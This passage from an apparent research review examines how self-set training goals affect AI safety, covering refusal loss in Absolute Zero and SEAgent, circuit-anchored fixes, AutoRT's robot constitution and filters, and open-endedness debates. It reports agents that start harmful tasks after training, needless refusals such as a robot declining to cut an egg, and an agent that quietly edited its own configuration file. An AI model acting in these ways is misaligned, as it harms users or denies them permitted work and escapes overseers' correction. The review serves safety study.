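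However, the starting models were not the instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow instructions and behave acceptably in conversation. The starting models already failed about a third of HarmBench. Their limited caution declined with self-set training, but the results do not show how this training would affect a model that refuses reliably. Better coding and reasoning could also explain part of the fall in safe rates, though not the fall in refusals on RedCode-Gen, which counts even useless code as a failure to refuse.

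Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models and measured the HarmBench safe rate every ten steps. The smoothed curves slope downward, which they take as evidence that the damage builds up gradually.

SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, showed a similar decline. A separate curriculum generator sets its tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. After this training, the agent completed something unsafe in 55.3% of 140 risky test cases, up from 39.5% before. In one case, it had refused before training to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers on social media, but afterwards it opened the editing software and started the task.

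Shao and colleagues gave the general 7B Absolute Zero model a short repair phase, training it on 1,000 examples from a safety dataset. This raised its HarmBench safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. They point out that the repair depends on human supervision, which self-training was supposed to reduce.

### Models that began with near-perfect refusals

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with instruction-tuned models, which makes their results more relevant to systems people use. They trained three small models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with another self-training algorithm, EVOL-RL, then measured refusals on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. The results below are for EVOL-RL.

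| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% |

Absolute Zero produced the same pattern. With both algorithms, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at roughly 70% to 75%. When Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for 5,000 steps, its refusal rate fell further, to 61.24%.

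This is a much larger loss than Shao and colleagues found on HarmBench, perhaps because these models refused more often before training. The tests and training runs also differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Holding the refusal features in place

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called Circuit-Anchored Evolution, which lets a model keep training on the same tasks but restricts how its internal workings can change.

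The method relies on transcoders, small networks that translate part of a model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Before self-training begins, the researchers run 1,429 harmful prompts through the model and estimate how much each feature contributes to a refusal. They keep the features that matter across three collections of prompts. This "safety circuit" contains between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features.

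Directly changing the strength of these features changed the model's refusal rate on AdvBench, which was not used to find the circuit. Switching the features off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while making them ten times stronger raised it to 99.4%. Changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The circuit therefore contributes to refusals, but the model still refused nearly half of the prompts with these features off, so other parts of the model must produce refusals too.

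During self-training, the program then maximises

L = L_evol − λ·L_anchor

L_evol is the ordinary self-training objective. L_anchor measures how far the circuit's features have moved from their original values on a set of reference prompts, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In one version that Liu and colleagues derive, each feature's penalty is proportional to the square of its change. Features outside the circuit can change freely.

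With the anchor, the refusal rate stayed above 95% for all three models and both algorithms. Capability, measured as average accuracy across benchmarks, improved about as much as it did without the anchor. The table shows two more tests, one on a larger model and one over a longer run.

| Run | Refusals without anchor | Refusals with anchor | Capability without anchor | Capability with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
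| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

Capability was less than half a point lower in both runs. Penalising unsafe replies with a separate reward model instead preserved fewer refusals and reduced the capability gains.

The harm to ordinary users may be greater. Liu and colleagues also sent 1,000 harmless requests and report that the anchored model refused fewer than 18% of them. A refusal rate near 18% would make an assistant very annoying to use. In their tests, increasing λ too far sharply increased these unnecessary refusals.

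The paper also gives inconsistent values for λ, 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, although refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5 in its test. The unanchored refusal rate is 69.85% for both Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The overall pattern is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

The anchored Absolute Zero models kept nearly all their refusals while still writing their own tasks, so self-set training doesn't have to destroy refusals. But anchoring works only on a model that already refuses reliably, and people have to collect the harmful prompts used to identify the circuit.

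### Is it the choice of tasks or the extra training?

In all of these comparisons, the later model had both trained on self-set tasks and gone through a lot of training with no safety examples, so either could explain the decline.

Absolute Zero's rewards suggest how extra training alone might weaken a language model's refusals. The solver receives a larger penalty for a badly formatted answer than for a wrong one. A refusal would presumably count as badly formatted, so any properly formatted attempt would earn more than declining. The goal space contains only programs, inputs and outputs, so the proposer cannot write a task where refusing is the right answer. The same would hold if people wrote the coding tasks and kept the same rewards.

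Shao and colleagues came closest to testing the cause. They looked through the tasks and solutions from Absolute Zero's self-play on the 7B coding model and found nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the correct solutions. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas the original method lowered it only to 63.5%.

The fresh copy never proposed a task, so a model's refusals can weaken without it being trained to propose tasks. But the tasks still came from self-play. The comparison varies the training method and leaves open whether human-written tasks would have weakened refusals as much.

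Both Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cite Qi and co-workers, who found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. This is good evidence that self-proposal isn't necessary for a decline, but it doesn't show how much of the 25-point fall in the self-training experiments has the same cause. Liu and colleagues also cite an analysis that links the severity of the loss of safety to how closely the new data resemble the original safety data. If that is right, the choice of tasks could still matter, because different task-setters would choose different data.

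EVOL-RL might already provide a partial comparison between human-written and model-written tasks. Its distinctive feature is learning without known answers, which does not require the model to write the questions, although Liu and colleagues describe it as training on problems that the model generates. If their EVOL-RL runs used questions written by people, refusals fell about as far with those questions as with the tasks Absolute Zero generates. Even then, the two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of who writes the tasks.

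#### Agents that learn from tasks they did not choose

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did not choose their own tasks. The researchers gave them harmless tasks from existing collections, such as navigating websites or doing chores in a simulated home. After each task, a program condensed what happened into a short note. The model's weights stayed fixed, but with each new task the agent received the three most relevant notes along with its instructions.

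The agents then faced harmful requests. In the main experiment, seven models each took three safety tests, and the rate of successful attacks rose in all 21 cases. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the rate of successful attacks on BrowserART, a test for web agents, in a version where agents kept adding notes as they worked.

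| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The effect depended on the content of the notes. Zhao and colleagues argue that notes from harmless tasks describe how to get things done and give no examples of when to stop. A note on lighting a stove is harmless by itself but can help with a request to start a fire. Giving GPT-4o more notes at a time made it less safe. When agents were also given harmful tasks and kept notes of their refusals, their safety declined less, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

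Part of the decline came from better command formatting rather than a loss of caution. In the household test, 18% to 39% of the replies that turned from safe to unsafe did so mainly because the notes helped the agent format its command correctly. Those agents had passed the test earlier because they had failed to carry out the request.

This study weakens the case against self-proposal, since harmless tasks chosen by other people were enough to make the agents less safe. But it supports the extra-training explanation only by analogy, because it involved notes in a prompt, which the researchers could remove at any time, rather than changes to the weights.

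### An experiment that would settle it

Neither the Absolute Zero paper nor any of these three safety studies contains an experiment that varies only who sets the tasks. Such an experiment could start with three copies of an instruction-tuned model that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

Copy A would train with Absolute Zero in the usual way while a program recorded its tasks. Copy B would solve the same tasks in the same order but never propose any. Copy C would solve human-written tasks of the same three kinds and similar length, chosen so that it succeeded about as often as A. All three would receive the same reward for solving tasks and train without safety data. Because A also trains on its proposals, the researchers would have to compare the copies both after equal numbers of solving steps and after equal total training.

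| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A, B and C lose refusals equally | Further training causes the decline, whoever sets the tasks |
| A and B lose more than C | The model chooses tasks that do more damage |
| A loses more than B and C | Training the model to propose tasks adds to the damage |

Each copy would need several training runs. With 520 requests and a refusal rate near 72%, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way, and refusal rates can differ by more than that between training runs. The researchers should also measure how harmful the replies are and how many harmless requests each copy refuses.

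An easier check may be possible with existing models. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the same Qwen2.5-7B as one of the Absolute Zero models, but trained on curated problems. If it also scored about 59.5% on HarmBench, like that Absolute Zero model, self-proposal would look much less important, although the two training methods differ in other ways too. For now, further training without safety data is the better-supported explanation, and we don't know how much self-proposal adds.

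## AutoRT: robot tasks proposed by a language model under written rules

Absolute Zero's tasks are programs that another program can check, but no program can fully check a task like clearing a table in a busy office, and a robot given a bad task could break something or hurt someone. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose tasks for a fleet of Google DeepMind's robots under rules written in ordinary English. They describe it as the first system they know of in which robots controlled by language models drove around real buildings, proposed their own goals and acted on them.

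AutoRT was designed to collect varied recordings for training robot controllers. Its task setter is a general-purpose language model that earns no reward and doesn't learn from the robots' results. It therefore lacks Alice's incentive to set tasks Bob couldn't do, and its proposals depend on its earlier training and its prompt.

### From a camera image to a task

Each robot is an arm on a mobile base, with a camera on top. One cycle has four steps:

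1. The robot drives to a place with objects in view. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the scene and lists five objects, such as soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.
2. A language model reads the description, the list and the rules, and proposes tasks.
3. A filter, which is another call to a language model, reads the proposals and the rules. It assigns each task to one of three controllers or rejects it with a reason.
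4. The program picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the chosen controller carries it out. The program then scores how much the recording differs from earlier ones, and the cycle starts again.

The simplest of AutoRT's three controllers is a script that reaches for an object, closes the gripper and lifts. The second is RT-2, a learned controller that can also open drawers or stand bottles upright, and the third is a person who operates the arm remotely. AutoRT chooses a controller before it asks the language model for tasks, and adjusts the prompt to match. It asks for three objects to pick up if it chose the script, but for ten "complex, creative" tasks if it chose a person.

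The filter's prompt includes worked examples. In these, the filter rejects putting a new jug in a water cooler because the jug is too heavy, peeling a banana because that takes two arms, and picking up a shadow because a shadow isn't an object. It assigns pouring a kettle into a plant pot to a person.

### The robot constitution

Ahn and colleagues call their rules a robot constitution. The most general ones adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. In their version, a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first rule, and must obey orders unless they conflict with either. Asimov ranked obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage the robots than the other way round.

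The remaining rules are more practical. The robot must not attempt tasks involving people, animals or other living things, or touch anything sharp or electrical. It must not lift anything heavier than a book or try a task that needs two arms. Under the final rule, it must follow any instruction a person gives about what kind of task to propose.

That last rule gives people some control over the choice of goals. Ahn and colleagues generated 75 tasks in five scenes with instructions such as "collect gardening tasks". When the prompt included the instruction, 61% of the tasks were relevant to it, compared with 28% when it didn't. Of the tasks generated with the instruction, 77% were feasible for the robot, compared with 83% without it. Pairing a random verb with a visible object produced only 52% feasible tasks and led to tasks like "open glass".

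### Seven months in four buildings

Ahn and colleagues ran 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months, with more than 20 running at once at peak. One person usually supervised three to five robots, or up to eight if the robots stayed in one place. The robots recorded about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions.

| Controller | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
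| Person operating the arm | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

The scripted program made 95% of the attempts, so the language model usually chose only which object to pick up. People handled most of the more inventive proposals.

The recordings were only modestly useful for training. After further training on them, an earlier controller called RT-1 picked up objects at different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from none, and wiped a surface in 3 of 10, up from 1. These numbers are too small to show much.

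### How well the rules worked

To test the system under ordinary conditions, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks it proposed in 64 scenes. They judged 228 (88%) to be safe and feasible. Of the 214 tasks that remained after filtering, 200 (93%) were acceptable.

The filter produced this small improvement despite many mistakes. It rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks but let 14 through, and it also rejected 28 acceptable ones. Ahn and colleagues consider rejecting too much better than rejecting too little, which is sensible when a wrong rejection only loses a recording. All 14 unsuitable tasks the filter let through were meant for a person, who then refused to carry them out. The test counts unsafe and impossible tasks together, so it doesn't show how many of the 14 were dangerous.

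In that test, both prompts contained the rules. To measure the rules' effect, Ahn and colleagues removed them from one prompt or both in five scenes full of things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They also tried a prompt that asked for unsafe tasks, with examples like poking someone with a pen. The table gives the share of tasks that were safe and feasible.

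| Prompt for proposing tasks | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Contains no rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Contains the rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Including the rules in either prompt made a large difference. Without them, filtering slightly lowered the share of acceptable tasks. Ahn and colleagues report the best results when both prompts contained the rules. That combination left 25 acceptable tasks, compared with 13 and 8 when the filter with rules was applied to the other two sets of proposals, but filtering the deliberately unsafe proposals gave the highest percentage of acceptable tasks.

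The likely reason is that blatant violations are easier to catch. The filter with rules rejected 34 of the 36 bad tasks from the unsafe prompt. When the proposer was also given the rules, it wrote only 15 bad tasks, but the filter caught 10. (This figure comes from the other counts, since the fraction printed in the paper appears to be a misprint.) The two checks are not independent, because a bad task that gets past the rules once may be more likely to get past them again.

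One scene contained a fire extinguisher. The filter that was given the rules rejected four tasks that involved moving it, because it was too heavy, but accepted a proposal to rotate it and check its label. Rotating it may not require lifting it, but none of the rules covers the risk of setting it off.

These rates come from the language models of early 2024 and are not estimates of how well a current model would follow the same rules. Putting a rule in a prompt still doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and Ahn and colleagues conclude from this that the system needs some human supervision.

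### Protections outside the language model

Several protections would have worked even if every task the model proposed had broken the rules. The robots had to stay inside a fixed area, and they paused when the force on a joint passed a set limit. Each had a physical stop button. Unless barriers closed off the workspace, at least one person had to keep every robot in sight. Staff removed objects unsafe for a robot to handle, and people checked each proposed task before operating an arm remotely.

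The force limit and the stop button act on the robot's movements, so they help even when a task sounds harmless. Removing dangerous objects limits what can go wrong before the model proposes anything, much as the placement area did for Alice. All these protections were in place during the 77,000 attempts, so we can infer little from those attempts about how safe the robots would have been with the written rules alone.

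### Constitutions generated from data

A short list of rules written by hand will miss unusual situations. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of AutoRT's constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a later Google DeepMind project, and try to generate better rules automatically.

One method of writing safety rules for robots starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. The model then writes safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the unsafe ones. Another program merges thousands of these rules into a constitution. To improve a rule, a language model invents a case in which following it would be wrong, then amends the rule to cover that case.

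The project also produced ASIMOV, a set of tests in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable. Some of the tests draw on hospital injury reports. The score is the share of the model's judgements that match human ones. Sermanet and colleagues ran the tests in an ordinary mode and in an adversarial mode, where they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

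| Rules given to the model | Ordinary mode | Adversarial mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In ordinary use, the generated constitution scored only 4.1 points higher than no rules, and slightly lower than a much shorter text. The detailed rules helped far more in adversarial mode, where the model needed instructions it could follow without relying on its own moral judgement. The comparison with no rules is somewhat unfair in that mode, because without a constitution the model's only instruction was to reverse its judgement.

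The best constitution has about 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3%, so a much shorter document provides most of the benefit.

More rules can also produce silly refusals. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also refused to let someone cut an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution needs common sense to interpret it and people to review it.

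A separate test covered the case where an attacker had already taken over a self-driving system's main model. A second model checked each command against the camera images and a constitution. Across seven driving situations, the best versions of this checker made no errors, but neither did a model with no constitution when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned it about manipulation. This supports having a separate checker more than it supports any particular set of rules. The result also depends on the attacker not having compromised the checker.

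### Starting from a human purpose

A constitution removes bad proposals from a model's list. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024; originally titled *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*) instead derives the robot's goals from what people want. Its framework is for robots that choose for themselves what to learn, and it uses four main terms.

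| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What people want the robot to learn, do or avoid, in any setting | One to three pieces of fruit in a container |
| Need | A desire that the designers build into the robot | Keep the battery charged |
| Mission | A desire that the robot learns, usually to match a purpose | The robot's own representation of fruit in a container |
| Goal | The observations that would satisfy a desire in a particular place | A camera view of two apples in a basket |

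The same purpose can lead to different goals in different places, such as putting apples in a basket in one room and pears in a bag in another.

Formally, a purpose is a set of outcomes to which a person gives a value other than zero. If U_P(p) is the value of outcome p, then a negative U_P(p) marks something to avoid. The robot describes outcomes in its own terms, m, and an alignment function f matches each of them to an outcome in the person's terms. A mission then takes its values from the purpose:

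U_M(m) = U_P(f(m))

Suppose a person assigns a value of 1 to having two pieces of fruit in a container. When the robot recognises two apples in a basket, f should match this to the person's outcome, so the robot also values it at 1. But if the robot mistakes wax apples for real ones, f matches them to the same outcome, and the robot values them at 1 too. The formula transfers the person's values correctly only if f is correct. Learning f is therefore a large part of the problem, and it remains to be done after someone has written down a purpose.

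A robot with several desires also has to decide between them. It could follow a strict order, in which it must fully satisfy a need such as not hurting people while it pursues a mission such as cleaning the house. It could instead weigh desires against each other, which is more flexible but could let a strong enough mission outweigh a safety need.

#### Has anyone tested it?

Baldassarre and colleagues offer definitions, proofs and hypothetical scenarios, but no experiment. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a much simpler version of the idea in simulation. The simulation had a robot arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. A person gave the robot a spoken purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects, and a language model chose the relevant objects from a list of those the robot could see.

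The program then started the arm near one of these objects. The exploration reward had three equal parts: reaching states that the robot's learned model of the world predicted poorly, getting within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and lifting that object at least 5 centimetres. The robot still chose what to practise within those limits.

Cartoni and colleagues tested the robot on 24 goals. It did significantly better with the relevant cube than two methods that had no stated purpose, and it learned to put the cube in a box, which the others had not begun to learn. It did worse with the irrelevant cube, as one would expect, since the other methods had no way to know which cube mattered. The rewards for approaching and lifting were also a substantial hint.

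The experiment shows that a stated purpose can focus a robot's practice, although each condition had only three training runs, except one baseline with nine. It included nothing to avoid and no conflict between desires, so it didn't test whether a purpose makes a robot safer. Cartoni and colleagues leave physical robots to future work.

Purposes and rules would probably work best together. A purpose gives the robot a reason to ignore irrelevant goals, but the robot could still favor a harmful way of serving that purpose unless a rule forbids it. AutoRT combined the two in a basic way by allowing a person's instruction in the prompt alongside the safety rules.

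### Reading a goal before a robot acts on it

AutoRT proposes each task as a sentence, so people can read, record or reject it before the arm moves, whereas Alice's goals existed only once she had carried them out. When the filter rejects a task, it gives a reason and often cites a rule, so designers can use the rejections to find rules that are too strict or too loose. The 14 tasks that people refused show that a human veto can catch unsuitable tasks that a model misses.

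That veto takes time, however. People checked the proposal before starting only in the attempts where they operated the arm themselves, about 4% of the total. In the rest, a supervisor watching several robots could press a stop button, but probably only after a robot had begun to do something wrong.

A task can also cause harm without breaking any of AutoRT's rules. One example is "pick cup" when the cup is full of hot coffee and stands next to someone's laptop. The filter would have trouble detecting the danger because its prompt contains the proposed tasks and the rules but no description of the scene. The scripted controller would then reach for the cup, close the gripper and lift. Its published pseudocode has no step that checks what is in the cup, and a force limit would not prevent a spill.

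Sermanet and colleagues built some of their test questions around this problem. "Place paper under this" and "Place finger under this" may be safe or dangerous depending on what "this" is, so the model has to look at the image. The image helps, but it doesn't show how the robot will move. By the success rates above, about 77% of AutoRT's attempts did not achieve the task in the approved sentence. Most of these failures were presumably harmless, but they show that the wording may reveal little about what the arm will do.

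More recent work at Google DeepMind focuses more on what happens after the robot receives an instruction. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used a video model to simulate how controllers would behave, which could let developers check for dangerous movements before a real arm makes them. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a model directing a robot's controller refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

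*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this newer model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed only when the area was clear. This is a developer's claim about its own product. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

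## What the systems share, where they differ, and what that implies for safety

The table compares the main systems on the four parts that designers fix. It also shows whether the setter and solver share weights, and whether the setter still chooses goals after training.

| System | Goal space | Success test | Setter's reward | Validity rule | Shared weights? | Sets goals after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
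| Asymmetric self-play (2017) | States Alice can reach | Bob matches Alice's target within a margin | The extra time Bob takes | None; designers pick reversible or resettable environments | No | No |
| Goal GAN | Coordinates | Distance within a tolerance | Labels for intermediate difficulty | None; the generator learns to avoid impossible goals | No | No |
| Setter-solver | Locations, colours or objects | Close match to the goal | Losses for validity, difficulty and variety | Learned, through the validity loss | No | No |
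| Skew-Fit | Positions or camera images | Distance to the goal, as a graded reward | None; rare states get extra weight | None; goals are modelled on visited states | No | No; people supply goal images |
| AMIGo | Any tile on the map | The tile's contents change | +0.7 for a slow success, −0.3 otherwise | None | No | Unclear; the student's input includes a marked tile |
| OpenAI's robot arm | Layouts Alice can produce | Every object within 4 cm and 0.2 radians | 1 for a valid goal, 5 more if Bob fails | Something must move and nothing may leave the table | No | No; people supply layouts |
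| Absolute Zero | Python programs, inputs and outputs | A Python executor | 1 − s if the solver sometimes succeeds | The program must run, repeat its output and avoid banned packages | Yes | Only if prompted, but its weights remain |
| AutoRT | Sentences about objects in view | None that affects the setter | None | Written rules, a filter and human checks | No | Yes, for as long as the system runs |

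### What remains of the setter

Developers can delete Alice once Bob is trained, though her reward for finding tasks he couldn't do has already shaped his training. Absolute Zero uses the same model to propose and solve tasks, so its developers can stop prompting it for new tasks but can't delete the proposer without deleting the solver. Anything the model learned from being rewarded for proposing hard tasks stays in the weights that people go on to use.

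This is a reason to test such models, but it isn't evidence of harm. A model that has learned to write difficult programs on request may have no tendency to set itself goals at other times. The refusal tests on Absolute Zero models can't show whether such a tendency exists, because they all begin with a request from a person.

Separate weights don't guarantee that the setter stops proposing tasks at deployment, either. AutoRT's language model shares no weights with the robots' controllers, yet it chose the robots' tasks throughout their seven months in real offices. Its proposals could cause harm directly, whereas Alice's could do so only through what Bob learned.

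### The case for reassurance

One can reasonably argue that self-set goals in these systems are fairly harmless. People write the criterion the setter uses to choose goals. Each goal lasts one episode, so the solver has no long-term project to protect. In most of the systems, a user gives the solver its goals after training.

Even strong critics of autonomous AI accept part of this argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make an AI system less dangerous, including narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions and limiting how far ahead it can plan. Most of the systems in the table have all three restrictions.

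#### People fix the criterion

Designers can fix a criterion without knowing which goals it will favour. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three things that can differ: the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter wants; the explicit incentives, which are the pressures the algorithm applies; and the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents pursue.

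In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things, the explicit incentive is a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence. Humans have desires that once encouraged reproduction, but they use birth control to satisfy those desires without reproducing.

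Goal setters clearly show the gap between what designers want and what their rewards encourage. The designers wanted a capable solver, but Alice earned the most reward for closing a door that Bob could never reopen, and AMIGo's teacher had an incentive to keep a competent student away from its real task. In both cases, people had fully specified the reward criterion.

The experiments reveal much less about agent incentives. They measure whether solvers reach the goals they are given, which doesn't show what a solver would pursue in an unfamiliar situation. Ecoffet and colleagues also make a more unusual claim, that it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, as humans partly have. The experiments can't test this because no solver in the table could examine its own reward and decide that something else mattered more.

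#### Goals last one episode

A short episode removes one kind of incentive. If Bob's reward depends only on the next 80 steps, he gains nothing by interfering with the goal Alice will set afterwards.

An episode can continue after a goal ends. In OpenAI's five-goal game, Alice earned most when Bob failed early, so her best choice of goal depended on how it would affect later goals. The policy and any physical damage also persist from one goal to the next.

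#### The user supplies the goal

This protects people from a solver that acts on goals of its own, but not from a user with a harmful goal. A solver trained to reach every state is also trained to reach harmful ones, because training counts a refusal as a failure. If 2% of the training goals are harmful, and the solver declines those but reaches all the others, its average success rate is 98%. It can score 100% only by learning to reach the harmful goals too.

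Designers can exclude from training the goals they know to be harmful, but this doesn't ensure that the policy will fail at them later. A goal-conditioned policy is useful because it can reach goals near those it practised, and these may include the excluded ones.

### From coordinates to sentences

How well designers can exclude bad goals depends on the goal space. Goal GAN's ant moved in a 10-by-10-metre square, which can be divided into 400 half-metre squares that a person could inspect one by one. A program can check a rule such as "stay out of this corner" exactly by comparing coordinates.

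Skew-Fit's camera images are too numerous to inspect, and the number of possible Python programs or English sentences is unlimited. With so many possibilities, the validity rule has to rely on general descriptions of what is bad, which makes it less reliable. AutoRT's filter missed nearly half of the unsuitable tasks in ordinary scenes. Absolute Zero's executor can confirm that a program runs, but its list of banned packages covers only certain kinds of damage.

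How dangerous a system is depends on both the goals its setter can express and what its solver can do, so a larger goal space doesn't by itself make a system more dangerous. Absolute Zero can express far more goals than AutoRT can carry out, but during training its programs run inside an executor that returns text. AutoRT's goals are simpler, but carrying them out moves robot arms near people. For most of these systems, the limits on the solver provide more protection than the limits on the setter. Developers would remove that protection by using the same goal-setting method in a system with internet access or a capable robot body.

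### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues treat the conflict between creativity and control as the central problem. They imagine two societies trying to invent a technology, one where scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another where a central agency decides what they study and whom they tell. The first is likely to discover more, including better weapons. They don't claim to know how to get the benefits without the risks, and say they offer few confident recommendations.

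They propose a concrete test, which is to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The later work on safe exploration comes close to this. With the protection that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues added, their cart lost many of its goals but their drone lost very few, so the loss from control seems to vary greatly between tasks. All of these experiments concern dangers that the designers could name beforehand.

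Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily makes the third worse. The experiments don't support a rule this strict. In the grid world of Wolf and colleagues, a safety penalty made exploration much safer while barely reducing its variety. Small grid worlds can't show that the conflict will stay mild in harder settings, but they suggest that researchers should measure its size in each case.

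### Are these systems open-ended?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that can be applied to a setter. An observer watches a sequence of things that a system produces, such as goals, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing everything up to time t. The sequence is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict:

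E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

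By this definition, an ideal Skew-Fit would stop being open-ended once it succeeded. Under its theorem, the setter's goals converge to a uniform distribution over the valid states, and an observer who has learned that distribution is like the person watching static. Goal GAN ends similarly, because a solver that can reach 98% of a maze leaves little for the generator to propose.

Hughes and colleagues expect such limits. They discuss AdA, an agent trained on a collection of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, which showed little new behaviour after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. The Absolute Zero-style runs by Pu and colleagues suggest that a huge goal space isn't enough to sustain progress either. The model could write any Python program, but it made most of its progress in the first 160 steps.

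#### What superhuman AI would need

Hughes and colleagues mainly argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. A system that outperforms humans at a wide range of tasks would have to discover things people don't know, and a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to contain those discoveries. They concede that such a dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance. They see agents that set their own goals as one possible way to generate the necessary experience.

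None of the experiments with setters can confirm or refute this. They show that self-set goals can teach a robot to open a door or improve a small model's coding, but these results fall far short of superhuman discovery. Chae and colleagues found that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable, which is a mild reason for doubt, but they tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that safety and open-endedness should develop together, because people must be able to understand and direct what the system creates. If its products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended from their point of view. Setters that state goals in words are easier to understand and direct than Alice, whose goals are physical arrangements with no explanation attached, but people who can read a goal may still not understand the solver.

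#### Is a fixed objective missing?

Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition and call for safety research before large-scale deployment. A central reason is that open-ended systems have no fixed, explicit objective to check their behaviour against. That description fits the systems in the table poorly, because Alice can change the goals she sets but not the formula that rewards her.

It fits some recent software agents better. The 2026 version of the paper cites a report that an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. An agent that edits its own instructions can change the criterion as well as the goals, so the evidence from Alice and Bob is much less reassuring for such an agent.

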